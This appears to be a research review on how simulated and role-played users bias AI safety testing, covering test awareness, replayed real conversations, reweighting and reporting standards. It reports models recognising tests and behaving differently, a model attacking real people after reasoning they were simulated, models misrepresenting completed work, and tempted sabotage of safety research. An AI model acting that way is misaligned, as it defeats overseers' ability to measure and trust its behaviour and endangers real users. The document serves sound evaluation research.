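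The models had trouble detecting a simulated user with an ordinary task. They did much better when the task was designed to tempt them to sabotage safety research, and their reasoning in those cases often included remarks that the situation was unusually sensitive and high-stakes. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Souly and colleagues point out that a test can still be valid when the task makes the model suspicious. If organic users bring the same task, it should raise the same suspicion in real use. The problem is greatest for tasks that few organic users bring, including many of the dangerous ones.

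### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has developed a testing method that needs no role-played user. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a model write the next reply. Three of them published an earlier version of the method in 2025.

The table shows results for GPT-5.2. For the first column of figures, separate copies of the model read each conversation and labelled whether it was a test. The other columns show how often GPT-5.2's own reasoning included a mention of an alignment evaluation or a discussion of how someone might be overseeing it. Scheming means secretly pursuing other goals, and reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing it properly.

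| Conversations | Called a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment evaluation | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.2 could identify almost every scheming test when asked, but mentioned an alignment evaluation in only about a quarter of them. Counting such remarks can therefore badly understate what a model can recognise.

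The close match between real and replayed conversations is less impressive than it looks. GPT-5.2 wrote both the original replies and the new ones, so they were bound to be very similar. If a new model were tested, the earlier replies in the conversation would come from its predecessor. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages.

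Better evidence comes from forecasts of how models would behave after release. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they had caused problems before. But those prompts were also an unrepresentative sample, so the comparison doesn't show that the forecasts were better because models recognised the test less often.

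Some forecasts were far off. Replays predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would misuse its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues mostly blame the error on technical differences between the replays and the live service.

The method also has limits that better engineering would not remove. The user can't react to the new reply, and past conversations contain few of the rare situations that worry safety researchers most. OpenAI's post *Predicting LLM safety before release* describes the method as a complement to traditional tests. A reader of the post asked whether the model's remaining suspicion that it is being tested is concentrated in the conversations that matter for safety, which a low average rate could hide. The researcher Ivanov says he has made tests for scheming that are indistinguishable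 from real use. If so, they would fill part of this gap.

### What gives the user away?

No published experiment seems to vary only the realism of the user's messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged Souly and colleagues' improved setup less test-like than the original Petri in 74% of comparisons, but they had changed the instructions and tools as well as the user.

Another of their comparisons comes closer to isolating the user's effect. In some runs, the tested model worked without a user. It mentioned testing about as often as it did with a simulated user, which suggests that the user's messages were not the main source of suspicion. But these were the sabotage scenarios, where the task itself may have raised so much suspicion that an unconvincing user could add little.

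A false environment can also expose a test when the user is real. Williams and colleagues replayed coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a model simulate the tool results. Another model then saw the real and simulated endings and had to pick the real one. The employees' messages were the same in both versions. The model chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulator could consult the original session, the code, past tool results and live services.

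There is some evidence on particular cues from the user's side:

- **Wording and format.** When GPT-5.2 sorted conversations, it relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". One of Li and colleagues' questions asks about "spontaneous phrasing, informal tone, or reactive follow-ups". The long, polite messages typical of simulated users would probably look suspicious by that standard, but nobody seems to have measured how much this matters.
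- **A request that suits the tester too well.** Souly and colleagues initially told the simulated user to look for misbehaviour. It sometimes turned an innocent task, improving a model's mathematics, into a more troubling one, teaching models to solve pupils' homework for them. After the researchers removed that instruction and adjusted the tasks, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, while a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 refused slightly more.
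- **Missing history.** Role-played users often have new accounts and no earlier conversations, but it is unknown whether a blank history makes a model suspect a test.

Almost all of this evidence concerns written test questions or users played by a language model. The closest thing to evidence about human testers is that the real conversations GPT-5.2 mistook for tests largely involved people informally trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. Williams and colleagues describe this only as an impression. It suggests that a model could recognise a crowdworker who is plainly probing it, though a field tester asking for a recipe would be much harder to spot.

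### Does suspicion change what the model does?

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they recognise a test, which would make them look safer than they are.

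Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them that the situation was an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was meant to test made a large difference, and naming the wrong objective moved the results in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly. This is good evidence that a belief about a test's purpose can change a model's behaviour, as it sometimes does in people. It is weaker evidence that wrong guesses caused the original gap, because the tests and the real situations may have differed in other ways.

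A model may also misbehave because a test seems to call for it, as *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes. Such a model would resemble Orne's good subject.

At least one recent model seems to behave better when told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. Peralice's experiment used a single task and took a few days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

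Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity directly. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or suppressing patterns linked to evaluation awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. These studies are strong evidence that awareness can affect behaviour, but the artificial changes may be larger than any a suspicious-looking user would cause.

Companies now accept that the problem affects their own tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post by researchers at Apollo and OpenAI, says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that its models detect tests and adjust their answers, and that they do so more with each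 generation.

The size of the effect on behaviour is much less clear. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 treated its situation as a test and let this "shape a substantive choice" in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company doesn't report how much behaviour changed or in which direction. Without those figures, nobody can use the 43% to correct a failure rate.

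Models can also mistake real people for simulated ones. Based on GPT-5.2's figures, if one conversation in 1,000 were a test, about 98% of the conversations it flagged as tests would be real. A model that was less careful in conversations it flagged as tests would therefore endanger real users.

During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so suspicion of a test can't fully explain what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important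 evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

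## How can a study check and correct for role-play?

Evaluators can correct the mix gap after a test has finished, but reducing the conduct gap usually means changing how people take part.

### Reweighting to real use

Reweighting means multiplying the failure rate for each type of conversation by that type's share of real use, then adding up the results. Take the invented test that used only hostile role-players, who made the system fail 20% of the time. Suppose the evaluator adds ordinary conversations, finds that 0.1% of them fail, and learns from logs that ordinary conversations outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1. The estimate becomes

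0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.299%

This is much closer to the true rate of 0.199% than 20% is, but still about 50% too high. The remaining error comes from the conduct gap, since organic attackers succeed only 10% of the time.

Reweighting could not have corrected the original test because it included no ordinary conversations. If the unknown failure rate in ordinary conversations is u, the overall failure rate is 0.99u + 0.2%, which could be anything from 0.2% to 99.2%.

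*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reweighted published results from a fixed set of test prompts. For each category, it multiplied the share of prompts that a model failed to refuse by the category's share of WildChat messages. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of sexual requests (81%) and requests involving violence or extremism (85%). But sexual content was much more common in WildChat, so the estimated failures per 10,000 messages were 115 for sexual content and 12 for violence or extremism.

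Yu and colleagues' claim that this method preserves the ranking of models is true only within a category. Across their four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests on average and a small Llama 3 model refused 83%. But Opus has more weighted failures in total, 200 per 10,000 messages compared with 137 for Llama, because it refused fewer sexual requests. The new ranking depends on the log, since Opus would be ahead again if sexual content made up less than about 0.4% of messages instead of WildChat's 5.9%. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) reports a similar change in a test of money-laundering detection, where a different model came first after weighting.

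Large weights also make an estimate unstable. If 950 of a test's 1,000 conversations are hostile, matching a mix of 99 ordinary conversations to 1 hostile one gives each of the 50 ordinary conversations a weight of 19.8 and each hostile one about 0.01. The effective sample size, calculated as for Anthropic's crowdworkers, is only about 51.

*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) guards against this when reweighting simulated players of economic games to match human players. It keeps weights between 0.25 and 4 and the effective sample size to at least half the number of observations. Such limits suit small corrections. In the example above, the limits on weights would leave ordinary conversations at 46% of the weighted total instead of 99%, and the estimated failure rate at nearly 11%, so it would be better to hold a larger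 number of ordinary conversations.

Evaluators who can't sort conversations into clear types can train a classifier to tell test conversations from real ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, the weight for a test conversation x is P(real | x) / P(test | x). *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) used this technique in reverse, weighting ordinary conversations to estimate how a chatbot would handle the attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers.

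This method also fails when types are missing, which is a problem in practice. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had recent OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. But for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agentic work, such as misrepresenting what work the model had completed, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, which contain little agentic work.

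### Giving people less to act

The most direct way to reduce the conduct gap is to recruit people who already have the need being studied. In *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026), 90 young adult caregivers described their situation and then talked to a chatbot about topics they chose. Half used a version trained for caregivers and half used the standard one. The participants didn't have to invent a person to care for, though they were probably not typical caregivers, since 87% were university students.

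Such people take longer to find, and those who most need help may have the least time for a study. They can also be harmed. Researchers can't knowingly give a suicidal person a chatbot they suspect is dangerous, or ask an experienced fraudster to defraud someone.

Participants can also bring their own tasks. In *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*, Russell and Grimes describe a Google study from 2005 in which 401 people searched the web at home over two weeks. Some tasks were assigned, such as finding the nearest branch of a supermarket. In other tasks, people searched for something they were "genuinely interested in finding".

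| Average per task | Own task | Assigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 287 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Different queries | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| Uses of the back button | 3.08 | 1.5 |

People explored more but tried fewer searches when the task was their own. Russell and Grimes think they were more engaged with their own tasks. The assigned tasks also supplied more words to search with and a clear stopping point. Part of the difference comes from the mix of tasks, because the assigned ones covered only local information, products and images. Participants had to think of their own tasks on request, so some of those needs may not have been pressing.

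Participants' own tasks are harder to score than assigned ones, because only the participant knows what a good answer would be. They also produce few of the rare situations that safety testers care about. Russell and Grimes therefore recommend using participants' own tasks alongside assigned tasks, which remain useful for testing particular features.

A well-chosen assigned task may be good enough. Borlund (2000), in *Experimental components for the evaluation of interactive information retrieval systems*, compared real information needs with invented ones and found that invented ones can be used if researchers tailor them to the participants. Borlund (2016), in *A study of the use of simulated work task situations*, reviewed 67 publications and found that researchers often tailored tasks too little and neglected participants' own information needs.

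*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) used a simple form of tailoring, letting its 146 participants ask for a different task if the assigned one seemed unrealistic or didn't fit their experience. Researchers who do this should record every swap, because participants may reject the unusual tasks and change the mix of tasks in the study.

Hiding a study's purpose can reduce demand effects. Russell and Grimes did not tell participants that Google was running their study, but some may have guessed because the tasks told them to use Google. This secrecy raises an ethical problem, because people agreed to upload records of their browsing without knowing which company was running the study. Red-team organisers can at least hide which of two systems is supposed to be safer.

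Researchers can also raise the stakes. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) chose familiar tasks with some emotional importance so that participants would care about the result. *Authorship Drift* (2026) offered to double the pay of people whose essays ranked in the top 10%. A bonus makes people try harder, but they may then write for the judge rather than for a teacher or client, as a student or employee would. Researchers also can't ethically make participants risk prison or an untreated illness.

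Longer studies give people time to stop performing and return to their habits. He and Yilmaz recorded participants' everyday searching and browsing for five days, then asked them to label the tasks they had done. With these labels, researchers don't have to guess people's aims from a log, but the method is intrusive. Five days is also too short to show what happens when someone comes to depend on a chatbot over several months.

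### Measuring the gap that remains

An evaluator can estimate the conduct gap from a small sample of organic conversations matched to the test by type. In the invented example, 200 hostile conversations from each group would be enough to detect the difference between 20% and 10%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Finding the 200 organic ones would mean sorting through about 20,000 logged conversations, because only 1% are hostile.

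The organic sample usually comes from an older system, because the public hasn't yet used the new one. If organic attackers succeeded half as often as role-players against the old system, the evaluator could halve the role-players' success rate against the new one. In the example, this would bring the estimate down to the true 0.199%. But the size of the gap can differ between systems. In the test of Pittsburgh's bus lines, system 4's completion rate fell by less than 3 points with real callers. Applying the same correction to system 3 would have predicted a rate of about 87%, but its actual rate was 65%.

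Old samples also become less useful as people change how they use a system. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) presents mathematical results suggesting that an evaluator generally needs fresh samples from real use, unless a small set of inputs accounts for most of that use.

Even recent logs can mislead, because users choose their own models. If people give their hardest problems to the strongest model, its record will look worse than it should. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that researchers can compare models fairly by combining a small experiment that assigns models at random with replays of past conversations. The large log makes the estimate more precise but can't replace the experiment.

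Some evaluators instead train a classifier to tell role-played conversations from organic ones, and treat a score near 50% as success. The constructed example shows why that isn't enough. Given equal numbers of each, someone could guess "role-played" whenever the system failed and "organic" whenever it didn't. If r and h are the two failure rates, the guesses would be right with probability

½r + ½(1 − h) = ½ + (r − h)/2

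Suppose role-players cause failures in 20% of conversations and real users in 10%. Even though role-players cause twice as many failures, a classifier may identify them with only 55% accuracy in an equal mix of both groups, which is barely better than guessing. If the best possible classifier has accuracy A, the two failure rates can differ by at most 2A − 1, but nobody knows whether a particular classifier is the best possible.

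A classifier's results also depend on its input. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text of conversations, all their simulators seemed close to real users because the conversations shared topics and vocabulary. Large differences appeared only when they compared descriptions of what the users did. Conversely, a classifier may detect differences in typing habits that have no effect on failures.

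Making a test look real to a detector is also easier than making it realistic. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) used a probe, a simple classifier, to score how much test prompts resembled real use. Rewriting the prompts raised the share that passed as real use from 14.8% to 26.4%, while random changes had almost no effect. Most rewritten prompts still looked like tests, and a higher score doesn't show that organic users would send them.

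A quasi-control group could show how much a red team's instructions shape its results. Organisers would give the same instructions to people without access to the chatbot and ask them to write the attacks they would expect a red-teamer to try. If those attacks covered the same subjects as the real team's, the instructions alone could explain the team's choice of subjects. This check would be cheap to run, but it would not show what organic attackers do.

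Organisers can also randomly assign testers different instructions and see how much the results change. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) did something similar with 162 people, who read different descriptions of a chatbot before using it. Their ratings reflected what they had been led to expect more than how well the chatbot performed. Each extra version of the instructions needs its own testers. Stable results show only that the wording made little difference, not that role-play had no effect, because every version still involves role-play.

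*Rating the Pitch* also checked whether its participants were human. Its web pages included a button that automated browsers could detect but humans couldn't see. Paid testers can now hand the work to an AI agent, in which case researchers may be measuring a simulated user without knowing it.

### Whose conversations can evaluators read?

Most of these checks need real conversations, which contain medical worries, work secrets and confessions. Companies usually can't share these conversations with outside researchers, as Sheahan and Carroll point out, so the best evidence about a model is often available only to the company that sells it.

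Privacy rules affect the sample even when a company studies its own users' conversations. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying details automatically and published only totals and comparisons. They also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats, which are for conversations people don't want to keep. People may well use Temporary Chats for their most sensitive questions, so the sample could underrepresent the conversations where a bad answer does the most harm.

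Asking users to donate their conversations solves the consent problem but creates another selection effect. *Promptile* (2026), a study of how people reuse their old prompts, recruited only students because professionals' prompts often fall under confidentiality agreements.

Outsiders can use public logs such as WildChat to notice a large problem, at least in ordinary chat, though the predictions are less accurate than those from recent ChatGPT conversations. In Williams and colleagues' tests, predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for the ChatGPT conversations.

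### From role-play to release

Evaluators can test in stages, using role-play where it is safest and real users where they are most informative. Role-players can try the most dangerous situations first, since a bad answer won't harm someone who is only acting. Evaluators can then run a supervised trial with volunteers who have real needs, as AMIE's developers did when they moved from actors to clinic patients. According to NIST, field testing can reveal "whether, how often, and for whom" a system helps or harms.

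A trial of 1,000 conversations can have no severe failures even if the true rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million. OpenAI therefore recommends traditional tests for rare but severe risks, and replayed conversations for the problems likely to occur in everyday use. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling.

The last stage is to compare predictions with what happens after release, which shows when to trust the method. Williams and colleagues tested OpenAI's method this way. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, and used the same automated graders for both. On average, the predictions were no better than assuming that each failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, but they beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed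 substantially.

Waiting for the public to find problems is a poor substitute for earlier testing. Ren and colleagues found that risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release, and they recommend red teaming and research on users throughout development.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a role-played test only if they know how the organisers ran it. Feffer and colleagues argue that instructions are part of the method, and that results reported without them are "uninterpretable". That goes too far for a claim that a failure can happen, which a transcript can support by itself. It is fair for failure rates and comparisons between systems. A useful report would include:

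- **Recruitment:** where the testers came from, what experience they had of the need or crime they were acting out, and whether a few of them did most of the work.
- **Instructions:** the full wording, including scenarios, personas and examples. Some organisations withhold instructions to prevent misuse, but they could still publish a summary of the harms named and the tactics suggested.
- **Pay:** the basic rate, any bonus, and exactly what earned it.
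- **Time and stopping rule:** how long testers had, how many attempts they could make, and who or what ended a conversation.
- **Comparison with organic use:** which types of conversation the test left out, where any weights came from, and how testers differed from organic users, if anyone checked.

Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 asks for some of this, but mostly in tests without role-played users. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, says a test should reflect real conditions as far as is practical. It also asks evaluators to record each change they make to a test and its effect on the results. But it covers only automated evaluations, mainly of what models can do. It excludes red teaming, studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task, and tests of how likely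 a model is to behave in a certain way.

NIST's recent drafts are similarly limited or very general. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft on the validity, transparency and reproducibility of automated tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments of a system's real-world impact.

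ISO/IEC is developing a standard specifically for red teaming, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. The project was registered in April 2025 and is meant to cover terminology, the choice of objectives and methods for planning and running an exercise.

The strongest requirement is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The International Network notes that an appendix on safety and security requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity. A developer that relied on role-played users to estimate how often its model fails would need evidence that organic users get similar results.
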